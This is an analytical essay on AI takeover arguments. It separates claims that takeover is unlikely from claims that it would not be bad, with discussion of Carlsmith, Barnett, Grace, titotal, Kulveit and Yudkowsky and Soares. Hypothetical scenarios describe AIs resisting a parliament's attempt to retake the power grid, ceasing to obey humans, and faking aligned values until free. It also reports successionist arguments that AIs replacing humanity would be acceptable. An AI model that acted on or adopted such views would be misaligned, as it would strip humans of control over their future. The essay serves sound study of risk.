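# "AI takeover is unlikely" and "AI takeover would not be bad": how to keep the two claims apart

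## Two separate claims about AI takeover

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive control over the future and humans cannot take it back. AI researchers, philosophers and company founders disagree about how likely it is and how bad it would be. A *probability claim* is about the chance of a takeover, usually by some date. A *badness claim* is about how much would be lost if a takeover happened. Someone who feels relaxed about AI may think that takeover is unlikely, that it would not be so bad, or both. A sentence like "AI is not going to ruin our future" fits all three positions, so a listener cannot tell whether the speaker expects a takeover.

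### Takeover, disempowerment, extinction and catastrophe

An AI takeover need not kill anyone. It does involve *disempowerment*, the usual word for humans permanently losing the ability to shape what happens to them. Disempowerment can also happen without a takeover. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales gives two examples, which he sets aside to concentrate on takeover: a small group of people could use AI to seize power over everyone else, or the world could grow so complex that humans no longer understand it well enough to steer it. Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss: "domination", in which AIs hold illegitimate power over people; "incapacitation", in which people can no longer build decent daily lives; and "disenfranchisement", in which humanity has no influence over the course of civilisation, though a person could still live very comfortably.

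Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define *extinction* as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. They define permanent disempowerment separately, and allow that people could survive and prosper materially under it.

A scenario makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that over fifteen years governments and companies hand more and more work to AI systems because the systems do it better and more cheaply. AIs end up running the power grids, the banks, the ports and most of the weapons. These AIs are *unaligned*, meaning their goals differ from the ones their makers or humanity wanted them to have, but the difference is small enough that nobody worries much. Then a parliament votes to take back control of the electricity supply. The systems stall, find workarounds and carry on as before, and no one can stop them any longer. Food still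 arrives, the hospitals work better than they used to, and elections still take place but change nothing important.

That is a takeover in which humanity permanently loses its power but its population stays intact. A violent takeover need not mean extinction either. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that a large share of humanity would die if misaligned AIs took over, but thinks it unlikely that literally everyone would. Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and very speculative, so they are weak evidence about the death toll, but they do show that a researcher can take takeover seriously without equating it with extinction. Conversely, a war with AI-designed weapons could in principle kill everyone without any AI ever being in charge.

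The fourth term, *existential catastrophe*, covers human extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. Unlike the other terms, it contains a value judgement. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord and notes that Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. On that reading, a world full of flourishing AIs might not be a catastrophe, and anyone who thinks it would be has to argue for it. Carlsmith makes the claim that human disempowerment would be a catastrophe the last of six premises in the case for concern. Sienicki and Sienicki instead include permanent disempowerment in their list of existential outcomes from the start, so a reader who accepts the list has also accepted that disempowerment would be bad.

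### Expected harm

To compare policies, analysts often fold both claims into one number. *Expected harm* is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be:

expected harm = probability × badness

On a badness scale where 0 is no loss and 100 is the loss of everything worth having, someone who gives takeover a 20% chance and a badness of 100 arrives at an expected harm of 20. Halving the probability lowers the expected harm to 10 (10% × 100), and so does halving the badness (20% × 50). Anyone who hears only the "10" cannot tell which factor was lowered, and countless other combinations give the same result, such as 50% × 20 or 100% × 10.

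The two people who arrived at 10 still disagree, and new evidence can show how. Suppose research convinces everybody that the chance of takeover is 20%. The first person's total doubles to 20. The second person's total stays at 10, because that person already believed the chance was 20%. Their total was low because they expected a takeover to be less bad.

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to defining risk as probability times consequence, because that treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same thing. They preferred "probability and consequence", and proposed that analysts list what could happen, how likely each outcome is, and how much damage it would do. Later practice has mostly kept the two quantities separate. Paté-Cornell (2025), a risk analyst, still has analysts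 compute both, and the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, without saying to multiply them. Multiplying is still useful for choosing between policies, but the probability and severity should be reported alongside the product.

Kaplan and Garrick also define "probability" as a measure of how confident someone is. They reserve "frequency" for the results of repeated trials, and there are no past AI takeovers to count. Someone who gives takeover a 10% chance is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000.

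### Who holds which combination

A person can accept or reject each claim, which makes four possible positions. Each has defenders, though some defenders match their position less closely than others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AI takeover is both likely and terrible, and he and Nate Soares make that case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Three critics, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), summarise the book's thesis in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* as the claim that present training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, and that once those AIs are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts Yudkowsky's "p(doom)" above 95%, citing Wikipedia's list of such estimates. The paper's main text defines p(doom) as the risk of human extinction from losing control of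 superintelligent AI, but a footnote defines it as the probability of existentially catastrophic outcomes. The difference hardly matters for Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die, but it could matter a good deal for Geoffrey Hinton, who is on the same list at 50%.

Carlsmith is a fair example of "unlikely but terrible", if "unlikely" means only "less likely than not". In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, so Carlsmith does not seem to think the danger negligible. Carlsmith grants that the loss would be much smaller if the AIs in charge went on to create a good future, but doubts that intelligent systems come to share good goals just because those goals are right. Noema's essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is a more straightforward sceptical example. It calls extinction by a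 rogue superintelligence possible but improbable, which is a claim only about probability.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards), comes closest to "likely and not terrible". In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans inevitable. He argued that no single authority runs the world on humanity's behalf, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things gain resources and power.

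All four steps are about what will happen, not whether it would be good. Sutton gives other reasons to think positively about succession: understanding intelligence would be a great achievement, designed minds would mark a new stage in the history of the universe, and humanity's own record is poor. Patel accepted the four steps but still worried, pointing out that the Nazis were human too and that kinship with our successors doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Sutton fits the box imperfectly, because augmented humans might count as humans keeping control and because he allows that some possible outcomes are bad.

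Matthew Barnett, one of Yudkowsky's three critics above and a founder of the AI company Mechanize, makes both optimistic claims. An April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them as separate points. On probability, Barnett doubts that any AI will overthrow the world's governments by surprise, expects unaligned AIs to seek legal rights and trade with people instead, and thinks alignment will probably be somewhat easy. On value, Barnett thinks unaligned AIs have moral value comparable to that of humans. In later comments on the same forum, Barnett calls the risk of human extinction credible but small, and says extinction would be very bad but would not destroy all value in the universe.

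Even in this case, both claims are ambiguous. Barnett thinks it improbable that AIs will seize power by force. The later comments suggest that preventing a takeover today might only delay an eventual loss of human control. If control passes to AIs peacefully and permanently, that is also a takeover in the broad sense. Bales uses the word more narrowly, for AIs that actively seize power, so one writer's low estimate may not cover an event that another writer would call a takeover. The descriptions of takeover as "very bad" and "not the loss of all value" are compatible only once it is clear whose loss is meant.

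### Two measures of badness

One measure is the harm to people alive now: how many of them die, and how the survivors live. This is what matters on a *person-affecting view*, which counts only what happens to people who already exist. The other is the loss to the long-run future, which may contain vastly more lives than the present. This loss matters on an *impersonal view*, which counts all the value in the future, whoever comes to exist. An event can be very bad on one measure and not bad at all on the other, as three imaginary examples show.

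| Event | Harm to people alive now | Loss to the long-run future |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid destroys all complex life | Total | Total |
| AIs keep everyone comfortable, then fill the future with nothing of value | Small | Nearly total |
| AIs kill everyone, then build a flourishing civilisation | Total | Small, perhaps none |

The choice of measure makes no difference for an asteroid. Barnett argues against treating AI like an asteroid, starting from the fact that AIs would replace humans and carry on. Barnett thinks a lethal takeover is unlikely, and that it would be terrible by the first measure but not so terrible by the second.

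To measure long-run harm, let *v*, the *relative value*, be the expected value of an AI-run future divided by that of a human-led one. A takeover then destroys a share 1 − *v* of long-run value, which is all of it if *v* is 0 and half if *v* is 0.5. Expected long-run harm, as a share of the value of a human-led future, is the probability of takeover times (1 − *v*). The *indifference premise* is the assumption that *v* = 1, meaning that a future run by AIs is worth about as much as one run by humans. Under this premise, expected long-run harm is zero at any probability of takeover, but the expected number of deaths among living people is unchanged. *Successionism* is the view that the change itself, AIs replacing humanity, would be acceptable or good.

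Where damage comes in different types, such as loss of life and loss of property, Kaplan and Garrick also kept a separate axis for each. Without separate axes, a reason that applies to one measure is easily mistaken for a reason that applies to the other. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects several reasons philosophers might give for denying that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. One is that improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better. Another is that our replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. Both reasons concern the long-run future, and neither makes killing a living person any less bad. Thorstad lists them separately from the reasons for doubting that disempowerment will happen, such as the technical difficulty of building AI powerful enough to cause it.

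### Arguing in the alternative

The two optimistic claims, "takeover is unlikely" and "if it happened, little would be lost", can both be true, and neither follows from the other. Lawyers make a similar pair of claims when they argue in the alternative, saying that a client never signed the contract and that, if she did, the contract was void. The second claim is conditional, so it does not concede that she signed, and it can be true whether or not she did.

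The two claims need separate support, just as a lawyer who argues that a signature was forged, and that the contract was void anyway, needs evidence for each. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues argue almost entirely about how likely a takeover is. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares present no real evidence that current training gives AIs alien motives. They also point out that language models have become far more controllable as developers found and fixed problems. If Barnett and colleagues are right, a hostile takeover is less likely than Yudkowsky thinks, but it doesn't follow that rule by AIs would be fine.

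Sometimes the same evidence bears on both claims, which makes it harder to notice when they are being conflated. In the 2024 entry, Barnett uses the human-likeness of language models to argue first that alignment will be manageable (GPT-4 reasoned well about unusual moral cases) and then that unaligned AIs would deserve moral standing (training on human data should give them our moral concepts). The first inference could succeed where the second fails, because an AI might be easy to control and have no experiences.

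The other error is to present a value judgement as a forecast. The term "existential catastrophe" makes this easy, because it includes a judgement about how bad the outcome is. Suppose two people both put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI takeover at 2%. One thinks takeover has a 2.5% chance and would be a catastrophe in 80% of cases. The other thinks takeover has a 40% chance and would be a catastrophe in 5% of cases. Their headline numbers match, but the second person's number does not show a 40% chance of an event that most people would want to hear about, because that person has decided it would probably be all right. Worried writers can make the same error in the other direction, by counting every permanent loss of human control as doom and then reporting the total as though it were a prediction of deaths.

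The distinction also matters because evidence bears differently on the two claims. Carlsmith chose 2070 as a cut-off partly because many readers, or their children, should live to see his claims confirmed or refuted. The test may be messy, since Barnett expects people to argue for years about whether AI has become capable of taking over. Still, a probability claim is about an event, and experience can eventually settle whether that event happened.

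Facts, including accurate forecasts, can only partly settle whether an AI takeover would be bad. We can learn how many people died and what the AIs are doing with their power, and perhaps one day whether the AIs feel anything. But that won't tell us how much it matters that humans are in control, or whether people who would otherwise never exist should count. Two citizens of the country with the useless elections could agree about every fact of their situation and still disagree about whether something terrible had happened to them. Sutton told Patel something similar, that whether we celebrate the AIs as our offspring or recoil from them feels like a choice. Carlsmith replies, in effect, that sharing power with AIs may turn out to be the right path, but that humanity should choose it knowingly.

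## Finding out which claim an optimistic argument denies

Most optimistic arguments about AI end in advice, such as to build it faster, regulate it lightly or stop worrying. Either optimistic claim could support that advice, so the advice alone doesn't show which claim the argument relies on. A reader can find out by supposing that each claim is false in turn and checking whether the advice still makes sense.

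### Three tests

Two tests can show which claim an argument depends on. The first is to suppose that takeover happens, keep the author's other beliefs, including those about life after a takeover, and check whether the author's conclusion still holds. If it doesn't, the argument depends on takeover being unlikely. The second is to return to the author's own probability of takeover and suppose instead that takeover would be as bad as anything could be. If the conclusion fails now, the argument depends on takeover being not so bad.

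Someone might argue that AI companies should speed up because today's systems do as they are told. This argument is about the probability of takeover. A person who thinks takeover would be the worst event in history could still accept it, but it offers no reassurance if takeover is going to happen anyway. Arguing that companies should speed up because AIs will be wiser than we are could reassure someone who expects takeover, but not someone who is convinced that takeover would be terrible, so that argument is about whether takeover would be bad.

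It is the practical conclusion that needs testing. "Takeover is unlikely" is already a probability claim, and nobody needs a test to classify it.

| Suppose takeover happens | Suppose takeover would be terrible | What the conclusion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion fails | Conclusion holds | A low probability |
| Conclusion holds | Conclusion fails | A low badness |
| Conclusion fails | Conclusion fails | Both together |
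| Conclusion holds | Conclusion holds | Either one alone, or neither |

A numerical example illustrates the bottom two rows. Some people would support slowing AI down if the expected harm, meaning the probability of takeover times its badness from 0 to 100, were above 15. One of them gives takeover a 20% chance and a badness of 50, so the expected harm is 10 and this person opposes slowing down. Raising the probability to 100% would bring the expected harm to 50, and raising the badness to 100 would bring it to 20. Both are above 15, so this person needs both optimistic claims. Another gives takeover a 10% chance and a badness of 10, for an expected harm of 1. Either change would raise it only to 10, so either claim alone would be enough for this person to oppose slowing down.

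An argument's conclusion can also hold under both suppositions because the argument isn't about takeover. For example, "Someone else will build it anyway" is about whether slowing down would achieve anything, and a person can believe it however likely or bad they think takeover would be.

The remaining test is whether "takeover", "we" or "humanity" changes meaning during the argument. An author may show that a robot coup is improbable and conclude that humans will stay in charge, though humans could lose control in other ways. "We" can mean the people alive today, the human species, or whatever thinking beings come after us. The simplest check is to replace the word each time it appears with a longer phrase that states its meaning there, then reread the argument.

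A February 2024 post by Barnett shows why this is worth doing. Barnett writes that, in an AI catastrophe, "humans would be replaced by other beings, rather than completely dying out". A hurried reader could conclude that humans survive, but if "humans" means people, those who have been replaced may well have died out. A population of minds would carry on, and with it perhaps the value in the universe. Barnett's next sentence is about the "total extinction of value", so the point about the long-run future is fair.

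### Claims about AI's values can support either conclusion

Two lists of objections to AI doom show why sorting arguments by topic doesn't work. An argument about what AIs will value doesn't necessarily deny that takeover would be bad.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, breaks the case for worry into three steps and looks for gaps in each. The steps are that AIs more capable than any human will probably pursue goals, that the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad by human standards as an empty universe, and that a large enough set of such AIs could take control of the future. Objections about whether AIs will pursue goals or could overpower humanity are mostly reasons to think takeover is less likely, while objections about how bad their goals would be can be reasons to think it would be less terrible. A reader who finds the whole list persuasive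 has accepted both conclusions.

On goals, Grace suggests that the market may prefer machines that do their jobs without looking for new ways to succeed at them. A machine could tidy a house using a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would work reliably and have no reason to acquire a mining company. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. This argument is about how likely takeover is, so it is just as reassuring if we suppose that takeover would be terrible, but offers no reassurance if we suppose that takeover happens.

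The objection headed "Maybe value isn't fragile" is different. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving a single thing out of an AI's values could ruin the future. An AI that had all our values except a dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that this example shows what happens when a value is missing entirely, and is little evidence about values that are slightly off. Human faces are fragile in this way, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, and a person writing out human values from memory might forget the dislike of boredom, but a system that learns from a lot of data makes smaller mistakes. So an AI might end up with values near ours and build a world about as good as the best utopia.

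This argument still holds if we suppose that takeover happens, because it is about what the AIs would do with their power. It fails if we suppose that takeover would be terrible, because that is what it denies. It also covers both measures of badness, since an AI with values close to ours would presumably not kill people on the way to utopia.

Grace sets a modest standard for "close". Humans would probably disagree with one another even after long reflection, so leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to other people. Grace concedes that this might still be a huge loss for someone who expected to help shape the future and whose values differ greatly from everyone else's.

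Grace also says the most serious way the argument could go wrong is that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the right values until it is free to act. Its real values could be almost anything, and the comparison with faces would no longer apply. Grace thinks the gap could be very small if developers avoid creating such systems, but it is far from certain that they will.

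The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, uses a similar idea for a different purpose in the "bullseye framework", published in 2023. The framework has two targets: AIs that don't want to kill or enslave everybody, and AIs capable of conquering the planet. Writers worried about AI takeover point out that most possible minds would miss the first target. titotal answers that developers don't pick minds at random. An AI whose main value was screaming profanities, for example, would not last long in development. Most possible minds also miss the second target, including all eight billion humans, none of whom can conquer the world alone.

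titotal sorts AIs into four kinds by whether they want to conquer the world and whether they could. An AI that neither wants to nor could is a flawed tool. One that could but doesn't want to is a friendly superman. One that wants to but can't gives humanity a warning shot when it tries and loses. titotal labels the outcome for an AI that wants to and can as human extinction or enslavement.

titotal expects AI to stay in the "flawed tool" and "warning shot" boxes for a very long time. Developers will fix the bugs that affect an AI's job, but they may leave the ones that would spoil a plan for world conquest. Any such plan would also include steps that no amount of computing can work out in advance. The AI would have to experiment, which takes time and might give it away.

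A takeover would refute titotal's whole case, but showing that takeover would be terrible would not, because titotal assumed that from the start. So the whole framework is about probability, including the half that deals with AI's values. Grace uses the idea that training gives AIs values near ours to argue that their rule might be fine, while titotal uses it to argue that they won't try to rule.

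The framework also depends on having enough time. titotal guessed that general AI was at least decades away and counted on humanity learning from a long run of flawed tools and failed rebellions. The faster AI improves, the fewer of these humanity will have to learn from.

titotal added a separate argument in the discussion that followed. A reader had objected that something smarter than you will get its way in the end, and that you will end up dead. titotal split this into two claims and disputed both. The smarter party doesn't always win, since a gorilla would beat Einstein in a cage match. And if an AI did take control, it need not kill everyone. titotal imagined giving superintelligence to a person who felt nothing about humans either way. Such a person might attack humanity in self-defence, but would hardly bother to vaporise the Sentinelese, a people who live on a remote island and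 avoid contact with outsiders.

The point about the islanders holds even if takeover happens, so it is a claim about how bad takeover would be. It is a limited claim, because a world in which only the Sentinelese survived would be a catastrophe for almost everyone now alive.

### Barnett on violent and peaceful takeover

Barnett's arguments are harder to sort because he makes both optimistic claims. His April 2024 summary lists, under five headings, his reasons for being more optimistic about AI and less inclined to support heavy regulation. Two of the headings, his doubts about a surprise coup and his hope that alignment will be fairly easy, concern the probability of takeover. For example, he compares AIs with genetically engineered humans, who might well become smarter than everyone else without trying to overthrow the government. This comparison gives no reason to think that an overthrow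 would be harmless if it did happen.

The heading on the moral value of unaligned AIs gives the opposite result, since their moral value would matter most if they gained power. But Barnett says only that he is happy to grant such AIs "some control of the future". A person can agree that AIs deserve a share of control and still object to their taking all of it permanently. To get from AI rights to indifference about takeover, Barnett also needs to claim that the relative value *v* of an AI-run future is close to 1.

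The other two headings do not directly deny either claim. Barnett thinks society over-regulates most technologies, so he expects it to regulate AI strongly without any prompting and concludes that campaigning for more rules would overshoot the best level. But the best level depends on how likely and how bad takeover is. A reader who thinks takeover is more likely or worse than Barnett does will want stricter rules, and may not agree that campaigning would overshoot.

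Under the last heading, Barnett gives substantial weight to people alive today, although many people in effective altruism, the movement he was addressing, put the long-run future first. He hopes AI will cure diseases and perhaps ageing. Giving living people more weight makes harm to them count for more in measuring how bad a takeover would be, but it doesn't make takeover any less bad.

Barnett still thinks a lethal takeover would be terrible for the living, so his calm about one must come from his views on its probability. He more or less accepts this. He ties the expected benefits for living people to his belief that alignment will be fairly easy, and says he probably wouldn't accept a 40-percentage-point rise in extinction risk in exchange for a cure for ageing.

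The February 2024 post is less careful. Barnett first argues from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. Total utilitarians have no built-in preference for humans, so they might welcome a very large population of AIs. This argument still applies if AI takes over. Later in the same list, Barnett considers people who care most about existing humans and fear that AI will kill them. He answers that AI could greatly lengthen and enrich those people's lives, but this answer works only if AI probably won't kill them. Barnett has moved from a claim about value to a claim about probability without saying so.

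The word "takeover" causes more trouble than anything in these lists. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit quoted a 2023 comment by Barnett. It described a future in which AIs come to do nearly all work, and humans retire and hand over real power while keeping their titles. The AIs' values slowly drift until the AIs stop listening to humans, who end up disempowered or extinct. Barnett called this somewhat likely and "very bad". Kulveit compared the comment with a 2025 essay in which Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize argued that the automation of all work is inevitable and good. Kulveit thought Barnett seemed to have changed his mind about whether the outcome was bad.

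Barnett replied that his views had changed, but by less than Kulveit thought. He said he had used "disempowerment" for two things. In violent disempowerment, AIs take power by force and against society's wishes, which he considers bad but unlikely. In peaceful disempowerment, humans willingly transfer power through law and trade, which he considers probably good or at least neutral. He pointed to another comment from 2023 in which he had already said that a peaceful AI takeover would be good.

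So the result of the first test depends on which kind of takeover the reader supposes. A violent takeover would seriously weaken Barnett's case for speeding up AI, while a peaceful one would leave it mostly intact. His claim about probability concerns violent takeover and his claim about badness concerns peaceful takeover, but people ordinarily call both "AI takeover".

Some cases are neither clearly violent nor clearly peaceful. When the parliament in the earlier scenario votes to take back the electricity supply but cannot, nobody has used force, but the outcome is hardly voluntary. Barnett's 2023 scenario is similar. Humans hand over power freely, and the AIs later stop obeying them. He says this is still his best guess at how things could go wrong. Someone who approves of a peaceful handover should therefore say whether they would still approve if humans changed their minds.

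Barnett is easier to follow when he keeps the claims apart. Another participant in Kulveit's thread asked about AIs that break no laws but buy up farmland for other purposes until many people can't provide for themselves. Barnett said he would consider it bad if large numbers of people became destitute and died, whether humans or AIs caused it. He also thought it unlikely, because automation would create so much wealth that welfare, dividends, charity and family support could provide for everyone. Other participants doubted that the wealth would reach people who had lost their bargaining power. They disagreed with Barnett about what will happen, since both sides agree that mass destitution would be bad.

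Barnett separated the claims most explicitly in 2026, in the discussion under a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on when to build superintelligence. A critic said that Barnett's whole position depended on the risks being low. Barnett admitted that his case for acceleration depended in large part on low risk, but he also gave a moral argument that he would hold even if the risk were higher than he believes.

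This second argument is aimed at people who oppose acceleration even if the risk is low, for the sake of everyone who might live in the future. That might be more than 10²³ people. If each of them counts as much as a living person, then cutting the risk of extinction by one part in ten trillion is worth as much as saving ten billion lives, which is more than everyone now alive. Barnett calls this way of counting ghastly because it gives almost no weight to the people alive today.

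Barnett concedes that the case for acceleration fails if a violent takeover happens. His objection to letting future people outweigh the living would still stand, but it gives no reason to think that a takeover would be harmless. Someone who accepts the objection still has to count the deaths of the living in full.

### Which step optimists usually reject

Few optimists set out their views in as much detail as Barnett. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for a pattern across many speakers. The figures below come from the September 2026 revision of the study, which they first posted in December 2025.

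The material was Lex Fridman's long interview podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke down each guest's remarks about AI risk into conclusions and supporting premises, and another model combined their answers. The models labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They also added premises that a speaker seemed to rely on but never stated.

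The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, for a total of 9,182 pairs. They classified 7,526 of these pairs (82%) as conflicts, meaning that nobody could hold both conclusions at once. They then looked for the root of each conflict, a disagreement that would remain even if the speakers settled all their other disagreements.

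| Type of disagreement | Share of roots | Share expected from the premises used |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the remaining 4%, approximately. The right-hand column shows the shares we would expect if speakers disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it. They disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as expected, and about values less often.

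The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually, and that people will have AI assistants that block persuasive attacks much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, and that humanity would get no second chance. Koçak and colleagues report that both treat human extinction as unacceptable. If takeover happens, LeCun's argument fails. So do two of the main optimistic arguments, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence and that AIs lack the drives evolution gave to animals.

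This is fair evidence that optimists on this podcast mostly reject the steps leading up to takeover. But the share of the disagreement that is about probability may not be 66%, the sum of the top two rows, because Koçak and colleagues separate beliefs from values, and some beliefs are about how bad a takeover would be. Grace's view that a trained AI would have nearly human values is a belief about cause and effect, but it bears on badness. So does the most common pessimistic argument in the study, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place in them for humans. Disputes about badness could therefore make up well over 11% of the total.

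Another reason for caution is that speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated across the whole collection, so many of those in the data are the models' reconstructions. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196, but they checked how well the models extracted the arguments, not how well the models classified the disagreements. The term "existential risk" also implies a bad outcome, so a guest who would welcome AI successors might just say that the risk is overblown. A reader of the transcript would have trouble telling that guest from LeCun.

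However, the method can detect conflicts of value. When the same models compared views on AI companions, value judgements made up about a third of the disagreements. The sample was too small to show that this share was higher than expected, but the result makes it less likely that the models miss conflicts of value.

### Why justifications for succession spread

Some people defend replacing humanity with AIs. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit asks why their ideas might spread, and for most of the essay he deliberately sets aside whether the ideas are true.

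Kulveit argues that ideas which relieve people's discomfort about AI will spread whether or not they are true. In his account, most people who build advanced AI know the basic arguments that it could end human control, and they also want to think of themselves as good. It is sad to imagine becoming obsolete, and frightening to imagine a future with nothing of value in it. People are also used to technology making life better, and few want to end up on the wrong side of history. They put the comforting ideas together from older ones, such as that humans are cruel, that favouring humans is a kind of bigotry, that AIs are our children, or that the outcome is inevitable.

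Successionism is one way to relieve the tension, but Kulveit lists "the risk is not that high" as a more popular one. If he is right, this may help explain why people move between the two optimistic claims without noticing. Both relieve the same discomfort, so someone who loses an argument about whether takeover is likely can switch to arguing that it would not be bad and feel just as calm.

Kulveit also describes a common switch between two claims. The modest one is that some form of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable, while the bold one is that the kinds of succession we are likely to get, if nobody prevents them, are good. A speaker can defend the modest claim when challenged and return to the bold one afterwards. Readers can catch the switch by checking what "succession" means at each point in the argument.

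One reader of the essay replied that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. The second point seems right, since people who believe they are saving the world can also see themselves as heroes. Kulveit answered that he had partly overlapping concerns about the spread of ideas about doom, and had notes on the subject.

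Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false. A drug may work even if the chemist who made it badly wanted it to. An account like Kulveit's can still weaken the evidence from many people agreeing. If AI developers would call the risk low whether or not it was, their saying so is little evidence that it is low, but their reasons could still be good and need an answer. Kulveit calls successionism false and dangerous, but he doesn't treat his account as a refutation. He argues against successionism separately in an appendix, where one of his arguments is that most people want their children to inherit the future.

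The account can also be wrong about a particular person. Kulveit suggested in his thread that people who stake their careers and fortunes on automating labour will work hard not to see the alternatives, and gave the founders of Mechanize as an example. Another participant replied that the founders seemed to have held similar views well before they started the company. If so, working there did not produce the views, though the views may well have led them to start it. Either way, where their views came from is not evidence about whether a future run by AIs would be good.

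### From "takeover is likely" to "everyone dies"

Worried writers can also fail to keep the two claims apart. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes from building a superintelligence to the death of everyone without mentioning takeover. A reader who becomes convinced that a superintelligence would take over still needs a reason to think that it would kill everybody. Readers can test a pessimistic argument by supposing that takeover happens and checking whether the argument gives that reason.

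The reader who objected to titotal at first wrote that you will end up dead if an AI doesn't care about you even a little and keeps outpacing you. A few lines later, the reader dropped the condition about caring and wrote that if humanity misses its chance to keep control, "you'll still wind up dead".

Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful in *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the book's online supplement. They argue that researchers are trying to build AIs far smarter than any human and will probably succeed. They say current methods give people very little ability to choose what future those AIs steer towards, and most of the possible directions aren't good. They compare a happy ending to a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. Anyone can invent stories that end that way, but it won't happen unless the dominant forces in the world are aiming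 for it. They add that an AI pursuing almost any goal could find something that serves the goal more efficiently than humans do, and that it would have no concern for us.

The whale comparison works well against some hopes but less well against others. A future in which humans flourish and govern themselves is quite specific, so we can reasonably ask what would bring it about. "Some humans are still alive" is much less specific. It would be true if humanity were comfortable but powerless, if AIs kept a small population for study, or if people survived on a few islands that the AIs never got round to using. To rule out all of these, Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the claim that AIs won't care about us at all.

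titotal rejects that claim. AIs learn from human data, and developers delete the ones that behave antisocially, so titotal finds it odd to suppose that they would share none of our wants. On the other hand, an AI could kill people without any ill will, by using up the land and energy they need or by making sure they can't interfere. How many people would die is a question of its own, and strong evidence that a takeover is coming would not answer it.

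The slide can change a headline number a good deal. Suppose someone thinks takeover is 90% likely and that, if it happened, there would be a 20% chance of everyone dying. Their probability of extinction from takeover is 18% (0.9 × 0.2). If they tell a journalist that they put "doom" at 90%, many readers will take that as a forecast of extinction, five times their actual estimate. Readers who took the 18% for the whole danger would underestimate it, because that figure leaves out takeovers that kill billions but not everyone, and takeovers that leave everyone alive but permanently powerless.

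Vague wording makes it easier to confuse the two claims. Barnett and colleagues open their reply to the book by saying that critics expect their work to "destroy the world", which could mean takeover, extinction or the loss of everything valuable in the future. Critics of the book can confuse the claims too. Someone who shows that a few million people would probably survive a takeover has answered "everyone dies", but has given no reason to think the takeover won't happen.

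## Splitting a risk estimate into its premises

A single probability of "doom" combines the two claims. An analyst can separate them by writing the argument as a chain of premises and giving each premise its own probability. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is the best-known example. More than thirty readers later gave their own probabilities for the same premises, so we can see where they disagree.

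### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with AIs that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These AIs also make plans, carry them out, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. They appear in the table as "strategic AIs." Each premise is about what happens by 2070, given that all the premises above it are true.

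| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic AIs | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
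| This grows until AIs have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

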